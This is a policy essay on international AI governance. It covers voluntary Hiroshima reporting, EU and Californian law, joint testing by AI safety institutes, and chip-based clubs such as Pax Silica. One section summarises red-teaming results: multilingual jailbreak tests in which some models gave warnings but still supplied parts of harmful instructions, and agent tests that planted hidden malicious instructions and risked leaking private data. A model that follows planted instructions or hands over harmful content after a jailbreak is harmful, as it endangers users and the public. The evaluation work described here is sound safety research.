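Of the 35 organisations that reported in 2026, 19 were new. Ten of the newcomers are French, and no French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, so its efforts probably brought many of them in, and some may lose interest when the presidency passes to another country. The newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Cohere, from Canada, is the only newcomer known mainly for developing large general-purpose models.

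There is a good case for including such organisations, because a model can be safe in one use and harmful in another, and a company that applies it to medical records or job applications knows things that the developer does not. Small firms also struggled with the first questionnaire because they often lacked information about the models they had bought. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable, saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

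But wide membership can make the framework look more successful than it is. The OECD accepts any organisation that works with AI systems under its broad definition, and a Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. If the G7 judges the framework by the number of reports, the OECD can raise that number by recruiting more small firms, which is far easier than persuading Meta to take part or OpenAI to disclose more. Staff who help newcomers also have less time to examine frontier developers' answers.

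The OECD can pursue both aims by asking separate questions for each role, keeping the form short for a small business and making it more demanding for a company that trains advanced models. But frontier developers can leave if the questions become uncomfortable. They also have some influence over the questions, since Microsoft contributed to the task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies know best which questions they can answer, but they have little reason to propose questions that would expose them.

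Governments could make reporting more attractive without making it compulsory. Fifty-seven countries belong to the Friends Group, which supports the aims of the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues suggest that their governments could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or award funding. This would work only if officials read the reports, because otherwise a company could qualify by submitting a page of links.

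### What the law requires of the same companies

Many frontier developers now have legal duties that overlap with the OECD's questions. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

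The table compares the main reporting duties for the largest developers. The EU and California both identify the models they cover partly by the number of calculations used in training.

| Subject | Hiroshima reporting framework | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | Suppliers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
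| Policy on severe risks | Describe it | Send it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it and follow it |
| Tests of a new model | Describe the usual methods | Send the results to the AI Office before the model goes on sale | Publish a summary by the time of release |
| Serious incidents | Describe how information is shared | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
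| Possible penalty | Removal from the OECD's list | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

The repeated questions cover how a company identifies risks, tests its models, protects them from theft, uses outside experts and assigns responsibility. A developer can answer much of the OECD's questionnaire from documents it has to write anyway. On its *Voluntary commitments* web page, Anthropic links the Hiroshima Code to both its framework for complying with SB 53 and its separate voluntary safety policy. According to *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025), the law had influenced even the first round of voluntary reports, in which companies cited EU legislation as a guide to their internal rules.

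Only the law requires developers to report on each new model by a fixed point and to notify the authorities of an incident by a deadline. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including unreleased ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An annual account of a company's general practices cannot replace these duties, because the company could introduce and retire a dangerous model between two reports.

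The OECD also asks about matters these laws leave out, such as digital education and support for the UN's development goals. It publishes its reports in one place, whereas the EU's AI Office receives most of its information in confidence. The reports are therefore most useful to governments that have no comparable law and no right to see what developers send to the AI Office.

The laws also appear to have had some effect on companies that had not reported to the OECD. Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The timing does not prove that the deadlines caused this, but neither company had sent the OECD a report in almost two years of voluntary reporting. A government that needs information from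 every frontier developer should therefore require it by law. It could use the OECD's questions as a common format so that companies do not have to write a different report for each country.

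## Testing advanced models together

Developers write the Hiroshima reports themselves, as they do the reports that European and Californian law requires. They choose which tests to run, how rigorously to probe a model and which results to mention, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Even a scrupulous company can miss a danger if its testers share its assumptions about how people will use the product. A government that wants to check a developer's account needs someone outside the company to test the model.

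*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls a test independent only if the testers can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. Testers must also be able to repeat the work and continue it as new models appear, and few governments can meet all these conditions.

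Testing an advanced model requires machine learning specialists, computing power and often the developer's consent. The G20 has no staff, and the OECD's staff mainly work on standards and policy, so neither was well placed to do this testing. A few governments had already set up institutes for this purpose, starting in late 2023, and could begin without waiting for a wider agreement.

### The network and its change of name

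The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of them are also in the G20, and seven are OECD countries. Kenya and Singapore belong to neither, but Singapore has since led more of the network's testing than any member except the United Kingdom.

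The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations in its mission statement, which built on a statement of intent from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the network's launch also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

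In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reason, which is that the science of measuring AI has to keep pace with the technology. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time. Its institute answers to the British government, so the network has no neutral secretariat like the OECD's.

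The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The American institute had already dropped it earlier that year, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its parent agency removed the word from an industry consortium's name in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, though one of the consortium's new task groups still deals with chemical and biological security. The network's new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The work changed less, because the joint exercises had been about measurement methods from the start.

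### Three joint exercises

The network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026, the latest from July 2025. The table is based on the institutes' reports and on Adan and colleagues' record of who did what.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three standard tests, one of them in 14 languages | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |
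| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability | Australia, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Agents, July 2025 | Four unnamed models, three of them openly available | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; hacking ability | Australia, EU, France, Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom |

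*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept". The network chose an openly available model and concentrated on method rather than new findings about safety.

For the language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and had native speakers check them. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on its own testing platform, Moonshot. Another AI model scored the answers, and staff at the participating institutes reviewed the scores in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. In some languages the models gave a warning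 but still supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The agent exercise was harder to set up because agents act through software tools, and the testers had to build imitations of them. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful. Others were innocent requests in which the agent would come across a hidden malicious instruction or need to notice that it was about to send private data to the wrong person. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that agents behaved safely less often than the chat models had in the language exercise. They warn that this comparison is only rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

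### What makes results hard to compare

The members mostly divided the work, and two institutes seldom ran an identical test. Japan and Australia came closest in the language exercise, when they reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing set-ups. In the agent exercise, France tried another model and another scoring prompt, while Korea varied the size of the models and how random their answers were. These variations help identify which settings matter, but they are weak evidence of how much two institutes would disagree about the same model.

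In the agent report, Canada's institute gives one model's overall pass rate in English as 57 per cent, while France's gives 60 per cent for what appears to be the same set of results. The two institutes may have treated unclassifiable answers differently. Seah and colleagues note that some annotators forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others readily marked cases as impossible to assess. The annotators also disagreed about what counts as harm, for instance whether an agent may send a doctor a patient's personal data without removing the name.

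Automated scoring adds another source of error. In the agent exercise, the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. A government therefore can't correct another country's automated scores by a fixed amount.

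A model can also pass a safety test because it lacks the ability to complete the harmful task, and pass rates alone don't show this. Canada's institute found that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they could not operate the translated tools. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

The cybersecurity tests, in which agents tried to solve hacking puzzles, had a related problem. On one set of puzzles, a search of the failed attempts found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of cases for one model and 40 per cent for the other. One task named a file that did not exist, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

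Test settings also matter, and their effects vary by model. Raising the randomness of the answers made one of the two models worse at the puzzles and hardly affected the other. The report's detailed analysis and its summary of key findings are inconsistent about which model got worse, so an evaluator who relied on the summary could adjust the wrong one. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each puzzle made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues caution that a more capable model might use the higher limit, and that a limit set too low would understate its abilities.

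### When one country can rely on another's test

If governments accepted each other's test results, they could save the time of scarce specialists, and developers would not have to repeat the same test for each government. Mutual recognition depends on common methods, access to the model, protection of secrets and trust in the tester.

The network has made the most progress on common methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several principles that members had agreed on by February 2026. Evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it fully enough for others to repeat it, check the records for errors and report how uncertain the results are. Members had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

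In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers automated tests that already exist, with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what it leaves out:

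- building new tests
- interpreting results
- red-teaming
- tests of agents
- assessments of capability by experts
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task
- tests in open-ended, realistic settings.

Much of the evidence on severe risks comes from the kinds of test on this list. Two institutes could follow the guidance and still reach different conclusions about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

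How to protect secrets in joint testing is unresolved. A tester may learn things about an unreleased model that the developer wants to keep from competitors. The tests can also be sensitive. A published set of questions about weapons could help an attacker, and developers might train later models on it, which would make the scores meaningless. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous data and methods of breaking safeguards. That is sensible for the public, but a foreign government asked to rely on a test needs to see more. The network would need a confidential channel for this, with rules on who may read what.

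So far the members have protected developers partly by leaving out names. Vij and colleagues name the two models used in the language tests but not which results belong to which, and the agent report names no models. This suits research on methods but makes the reports nearly useless to an official who has to decide about a particular product.

Trust in other countries' testers is growing in small ways. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English agent tasks, and such checks show whether a partner's work is sound. But checking scores in a joint research project is easier than accepting a foreign institute's verdict when the model is new, the developer is powerful and the institute's own government wants the product to succeed. The network has not faced that situation in its joint exercises.

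### Who gets access to the models

Developers decide who may test a closed model before release, and on what terms, unless a law requires otherwise. The American and British institutes have the best access. They jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, according to *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024). OpenAI has also worked with both. These arrangements are voluntary, and Hersey already saw the British government leaning away from making access compulsory.

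A company that grants access voluntarily may show trusted testers more than the law could require, and testing can start without legislation. But the company can also withdraw access, limit the time available or choose which version to hand over. An institute that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful about its findings.

The other members can test models that anyone may download, and the joint exercises mostly used these. To learn about an unreleased closed model, they mostly depend on what the American or British institute is willing and allowed to share. The EU is better placed than most because its AI Office receives developers' own test results.

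Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three joint exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Kenya's researchers added risks that others might have missed and are credited as co-authors, but nothing in the record indicates that they could repeat the test without Singapore's help.

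Money doesn't fully explain this, since Canada is rich and was in much the same position. The published reports don't establish whether either country chose its role, and they may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models, lead part of the exercise and keep using the tests it helped build, under written terms that last several years. Coordinators could meet most of these conditions immediately for openly available models, but they would need the developers' consent for closed ones.

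### Where the arrangement falls short

The network cannot delay a release. If its members found a dangerous capability in a new model, they could warn the developer and their own governments, but only a national authority or the EU could order the developer to hold the model back. A bad result from a single institute cannot delay a release either, unless the institute's government has the legal power to act on it. A test report that appears only after the product is on sale is a warning sign, because it can no longer influence the decision to release.

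Another weakness is the slow pace of joint testing. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after July 2025, so none has covered the models released since then. The members have kept working, as the guidance shows, but a government cannot learn from guidance what the latest models can do. If the network holds no further exercise in 2027, it will be fair to regard it as a standards group that no longer tests models.

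The network also depends on the priorities of a few governments. The United States helped to lead the pilot, played only a minor role in the language exercise and took no part in the agent exercise. The testers still used software published by the American institute for one of the hacking tests, and the 2026 guidance builds on American guidance. Published tools can remain in use after American policy changes. Access to American developers' unreleased models is much harder to replace, as are the staff and computers that Singapore and the United Kingdom have supplied.

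China is not a member, so its evaluators have no part in setting the methods and Beijing has little reason to accept the results. The institutes can still download and test open Chinese models without permission, but any exchange with China on testing has to take place elsewhere, for example in direct talks with the United States.

Work with other non-members was modest in 2026. Members planned to meet at the AI summit in India in February to compare lessons and try their approaches on practical uses, and in July they met companies and civil society groups in Seoul. Neither event was a joint test with a government outside the network. India would be an obvious partner for such a test, because the automated judges did poorly in Hindi and Telugu and no Indian institute took part to help correct them.

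## Building a club that states want to join

Most bodies that deal with advanced AI rely on voluntary cooperation and have little to withhold from a state that refuses. A government that stays outside the network of AI institutes, for example, loses little more than a share in research on testing methods. A club that offers a valuable benefit can ask for more, because a state that wants the benefit badly enough will accept conditions it would reject in the G20.

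### Excludable benefits and free-riding

Economists call a good excludable if its suppliers can stop people who don't pay from using it. In 1965 the American economist James Buchanan analysed excludable goods that people share, such as a swimming pool. Members split the cost, and anyone who refuses to pay cannot swim. Buchanan mainly asked how large such a club should be, since each new member lowers everyone's bill but makes the pool more crowded. For international agreements, the power to exclude matters more, because it gives people a reason to pay.

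A stable climate is not excludable, so a country can benefit from other countries' emission cuts without making its own. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, shows how strong this temptation to free-ride is. In the simplest version of his model, a country acting alone considers only the damage that it suffers itself:

national carbon price = country's share of world output × worldwide damage from one more ton of CO₂

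A country with a tenth of the world's output would therefore set its carbon price at a tenth of the damage a ton of emissions does. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, the average price would also be a tenth of the efficient one. For the actual mix of large and small economies, Nordhaus estimates the average at about 12 per cent of the efficient price.

Countries that form a voluntary group do only slightly better. The larger the group, the deeper the cuts each member must make, and the more a member gains by leaving while the others keep cutting. When the countries in the model are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

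Trade agreements and military alliances have largely overcome this problem, and Nordhaus attributes their success to their being clubs. He gives four conditions for a successful one:

- The members have something of common benefit to share.
- Each member gains more than it pays in dues, which may be money or obligations.
- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves.
- No member wants to leave.

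### How a climate club would work

Nordhaus proposes that members of a climate club commit to a minimum carbon price at home, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each government then chooses whether to cut emissions or pay the tariff.

He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with four target prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. When the tariff was zero, no region joined at any target price. The table shows the results for tariffs above zero.

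| Target price per ton of CO₂ | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Tariffs of 3 per cent or more secure all the potential gains from cooperation |
| $50 | Tariffs of 5 per cent or more secure nearly all of them |
| $100 | The club secures very little of them except at the highest tariffs |

At a target carbon price of $100 a ton, cutting emissions costs so much that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. The club then has few members, so its tariff affects less of the outsiders' trade and hurts them less. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one. A club that demands more than its penalty can enforce may achieve less than one with modest demands.

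The penalties cost the members little. With a $50 target and a 6 per cent tariff, two regions stayed out, and the world gained $228 billion a year while losing $0.7 billion through distorted trade. Nordhaus also modelled the original Kyoto Protocol as a club without penalties, and that club collapsed in every simulation.

These results come from a model with favourable assumptions. In the model, governments act only on their national economic interest, trade law allows the tariff, and outsiders are not allowed to retaliate. A real club would face angry trading partners from the start, and a small one would have little leverage over them.

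### What an AI club could withhold

If one country stops its developers from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, people everywhere are safer, whether or not their governments have joined the club. To attract members, the club therefore has to offer something it can keep from outsiders.

| Benefit | How members can withhold it | How outsiders can get round this |
|---|---|---|
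| Advanced chips | Export controls | Smuggling, or buying rival chips |
| Computing power | Limits on whom data centres may serve | Renting from data centres in third countries |
| Advanced models | Orders to developers to block foreign users | Downloading open-weight models |
| Market access | Tariffs or bans on imports | Selling elsewhere |

Chips are the strongest candidate because so few companies can make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares them with nuclear technology. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, or even months, so a state cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

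Withholding chips has another advantage over a tariff, which does nothing directly to reduce an outsider's emissions. A state without advanced chips will find it harder to train a dangerous model, so export controls can limit the danger even if they fail to persuade the state to join.

In another respect, AI is harder to govern through a club than climate is. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a club that covers most emissions deals with most of the problem. But a single developer outside an AI club might cause a catastrophe. Nordhaus left out damage that becomes catastrophic past a threshold, noting that it would raise different design problems. The number of members is a poor measure of an AI club's success if the most dangerous developers are outside it.

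### Three proposals

Researchers and one frontier developer have proposed clubs for advanced AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify states. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies in a June 2026 essay. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes and criticises his proposal.

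| Proposal | Entry condition | Benefit | Penalty for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states (Trager and colleagues) | A state's AI rules, and its enforcement of them, meet common standards | Trade with other certified states | Bans on importing their AI-based goods and possibly on selling them chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | A state follows agreed safeguards for frontier AI and tracks its chips | Permission to buy state-of-the-art chips in large numbers | No such purchases until the state complies |
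| Coalition of democracies (Amodei, as Ryan describes it) | A state is a democracy and a trusted partner | Shared chips and chipmaking technology | Restricted access for adversaries |

Under the certification scheme, an International AI Organization would assess governments, not companies or individual models. It would follow the example of the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that a few major players could start it by agreeing on minimum standards. One standard would require members to ban imports of goods that integrate AI systems from uncertified states. Each new member would close its market to these goods, so staying outside would become more expensive as the club grew.

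The import ban would be difficult to apply. Customs officers can inspect goods but cannot tell whether someone used an uncertified AI system to design them. As companies use AI for more of their work, a broad ban could cover most of a country's exports. Members would probably have to limit the ban to a few products, such as software and machines that run AI systems, but this would put less pressure on outsiders to join.

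Belfield's agreement has a simpler penalty. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state that failed to meet the required safeguards until it complied. An international agency would set the safeguards and monitor whether states followed them. The controls would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so they would not affect ordinary electronics.

Belfield would introduce this in stages. Governments would begin with a register of advanced chips, which might require reports from only six companies. They would then audit suppliers, require security features in the chips themselves, and finally make sales depend on the agency's safeguards. Only five chip-producing economies would need to take an active part: Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Belfield expects them to cooperate because they would not want a "compute haven"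 to undercut their rules. The plan assumes that developers will continue to need ever more computing power to make the best models.

According to Ryan, Amodei wants strict domestic regulation, with independent testing of models above a computing threshold and government power to block any model that poses unacceptable risks. Those risks concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The democracies in the coalition would coordinate their regulation. But Anthropic stands to benefit, because restricting adversaries' access to chips would also handicap its Chinese competitors.

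The certification scheme and the Secure Chips Agreement are open, at least on paper, to any state that adopts the required rules. Membership in Amodei's coalition also depends on a state's political system, so an undemocratic government could regulate its developers perfectly and still be excluded. The prospect of getting chips would therefore give it no reason to adopt the coalition's rules.

### A worked example

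The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that access to a club's chips is worth 10 to a state, and that complying with the club's safety rules would cost it 4. Membership is then worth 6. If the state stays out, it can still get what rival suppliers offer. It joins if:

value of the club's chips − cost of compliance > value of outside supply

| Situation | Inside the club | Outside the club | Decision |
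|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supply is worth 7 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 | Stays out |
| Outside supply is worth 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 | Joins |
| Outside supply is worth 7, but compliance costs only 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 | Joins |
| Outside supply is worth 7, but outsiders pay a penalty of 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Joins |
| Members sell chips to outsiders on the same terms | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 | Stays out |

In the first row, the club's chips are better than the alternative, but not by enough to make compliance worthwhile. The members could relax their rules, as in the third row, but they would get less safety in return. They could also add a penalty, such as a tariff, if they were prepared for retaliation.

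If members sell chips through separate deals with individual countries, a state can get the full benefit of membership without accepting any conditions. Each such deal weakens the club, even if the seller has good commercial or diplomatic reasons for it.

The example also shows who is likely to join. A small country with no chip industry has few alternatives, so it will accept fairly demanding rules. A large country that makes its own chips and models has much less to gain from joining. The club may therefore attract many states with no frontier developers, while the states whose developers most worry its members have the least reason to join.

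### Rival chips, smuggling and open-weight models

The club's own policies can raise the value of outside supply over time. When members refuse to sell chips to a country, its companies buy from other suppliers, who can use the income to improve their products. An alternative worth 3 in the example might be worth 7 a few years later. Nordhaus's model does not capture this because each country in it makes only one decision.

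Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking. In 2024 he considered smuggling relatively minor and thought that countries cut off from the best chips were years, if not decades, away from self-sufficiency. An illicit market still exists, and Outlook India reports that unauthorised sales of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies drew renewed attention in 2026.

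Companies can also use chips without importing them. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China and other "countries of concern" from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. Enforcement now depends as much on the countries that host such data centres as on those that make the chips.

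A club that relies on chips has to know what happens to them after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Different checks would establish whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyers and users are legitimate, or whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose. A location check would miss a foreign customer who rents an authorised chip over the internet, so a club would need to combine several methods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that these methods could also help to monitor future international agreements on AI.

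Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and no club can take it back. People's Daily Online's *China's blueprint for global AI governance* cites two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025 as evidence that "blockades rarely succeed". The article claims that one of them outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5, but the source is Chinese state media, and such comparisons go out of date within months.

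Open-weight models weaken a club much more if it offers access to models than if it offers chips. A government can download a model for free, but it still needs many chips to run the model for millions of people. However, many public services and companies don't need the most capable model. If a free model is good enough, and older or rival chips can run it, a state may decide that the club's benefit is not worth the conditions.

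The falling cost of training also weakens the club. Belfield's point that developers need a constant supply of new chips applies to those who want to stay at the frontier. A developer willing to wait a few years to reproduce a dangerous capability may manage with fewer or older chips.

### Pax Silica from December 2025 to November 2026

Pax Silica is the closest governments have come to building a supply club for AI. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The OECD, the EU, Canada and Taiwan attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

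The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes an economic partnership between governments that extends from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. The closest it comes to a membership benefit is a promise to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology, which commits the signatories only to try. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology, so each government continues to set its own export rules.

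Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, thinks the G7 and G20 are not well suited to supporting innovation in AI. He also wants the initiative to help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He says the compact's emphasis on digital sovereignty may encourage states to invest in duplicate and inefficient technology.

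Membership grew quickly. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama joined at the June 2026 summit, according to Outlook India. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members, which would match ITIF's figure if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

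At the same summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and chips, cross-border investment, and innovation in both open and closed models. Such innovation may be good for their companies, but an open model published in a member country is also available to outsiders. Helberg told the summit that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity and not "through the lens of restriction", The National reported.

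The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more concerned with security. Its first ten signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today published the full text with the State Department's introduction. The ten governments define two things that they will protect together:

- Sensitive technologies are those essential to AI supply chains whose theft, transfer or misuse could harm the participants or give "hostile actors" a significant advantage. They include goods, software, materials and knowledge.
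- Critical infrastructure means the systems on which those supply chains depend, such as ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The signatories also resolved to create working groups. The State Department listed five proposed groups, which would deal with:

1. pro-innovation policy
2. the use of AI in key sectors
3. supply chain cooperation
4. safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
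5. AI security and resilience.

Participants discussed what these groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

Outlook India reports that the signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains to protect from China's influence. The published declaration contains definitions but no such list, and it does not name China. The governments may have agreed to the list separately or left it for the working groups.

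Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, but it is unclear whether they did. The ten confirmed signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, two of the five economies whose cooperation Belfield considers essential for controlling chips.

### How Pax Silica compares with the theory

The table judges Pax Silica by Nordhaus's four conditions.

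| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Something of common benefit to share | Met: more reliable supplies of chips, minerals and energy help every member |
| Gains greater than dues | Probably met, because members have promised little |
| Cheap exclusion of outsiders | Partly met: members can restrict exports, but the texts do not tie access to membership |
| No member wants to leave | Untested, since membership has not yet required a costly choice |

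The theory would predict this rapid growth because the club requires very little of its members. In Nordhaus's model, most regions joined when the target price was low, even if the tariff was also small. The 25 signatures are evidence that governments want closer relations with the United States or better access to its technology, but they give little indication of whether those governments would accept demanding rules.

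None of Pax Silica's three published texts sets a safety condition for entry. In the founding declaration, governments recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security, but a state can sign without requiring its developers to test models, report incidents or protect the public from dangerous capabilities. The San Francisco signatories mention misuse of technology only when defining what they want to protect. The State Department may have other criteria for choosing partners, but these texts do not include them.

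The proposed group on AI security and resilience may not fill this gap, because securing an AI system usually means protecting it from thieves and saboteurs, while safety also concerns the harm that the system itself can do. A developer could guard a model perfectly and still sell a product that helps its customers carry out cyberattacks. The group will have gone beyond supply chains if it writes standards for testing models before release, but not if it deals only with theft and the protection of data centres.

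Members do get some practical advantages. Helberg announced a service called Pax Pass, which would speed up customs for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. This is a club benefit because members could easily deny it to others. But faster shipping is worth much less than access to chips, and it could not persuade a reluctant government to regulate its developers.

Access to advanced models has been less dependable. In the same month as the summit, the United States temporarily blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, including for Pax Silica members, who learned that signing the declaration did not guarantee access. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American technological dominance, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding".

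For the same reason, the United States has most of the power in the arrangement. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) note that some observers call Pax Silica a club whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply. In practice, the American government decides who may buy American chips and can tighten or loosen its rules without asking the other signatories. Belfield's agreement would require the members to use that power together for a stated purpose.

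Pax Silica could become more like the Secure Chips Agreement if its members made large chip purchases conditional on a few safety rules. They might start by requiring each buyer country to keep a register of its advanced chips and to report large training runs. They could also require countries with frontier developers to mandate independent tests before release. Six of the first ten San Francisco signatories belong to the network of AI institutes, so they already have people who could help judge those tests.

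Modest rules would be a sensible start. Every region in Nordhaus's model preferred a weak agreement to none, and the club lost members when it asked for too much. The greater obstacle is political, because the United States would have to accept the same rules for its own developers, and its government has recently put more effort into limiting new AI regulation than into spreading it. Some members might also object. Belfield expects Gulf states to resent such limits if they buy many chips but do not regulate frontier AI effectively, and two Gulf states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are among the first ten signatories.

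### China's objection to exclusive groupings

The Chinese government objects to such clubs in principle. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng reports. People's Daily Online goes further, accusing unnamed countries of creating an "intelligence divide" and of abusing export controls to hold back China and the developing world. Its alternative is a broad body under the UN, such as the one China has proposed.

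American officials answer that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. According to VOA, the State Department said at the launch that the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use their position to pressure buyers. This aim is reasonable, and China's control over some critical minerals gives other countries cause for concern. But the reply is less convincing because the American government released its rule on data centres, which is directed at Chinese companies, on the day of the signing.

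A better defence of clubs is that they must withhold something from non-members to give states a reason to join, so some exclusion is unavoidable. Clubs should be judged by whether an excluded state can do anything to gain access. Belfield points out that existing American controls cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would let it regain access by meeting verifiable standards. Pax Silica has published no comparable conditions, so a Chinese official who wanted to test whether the United States would really grant access would not know what to offer.

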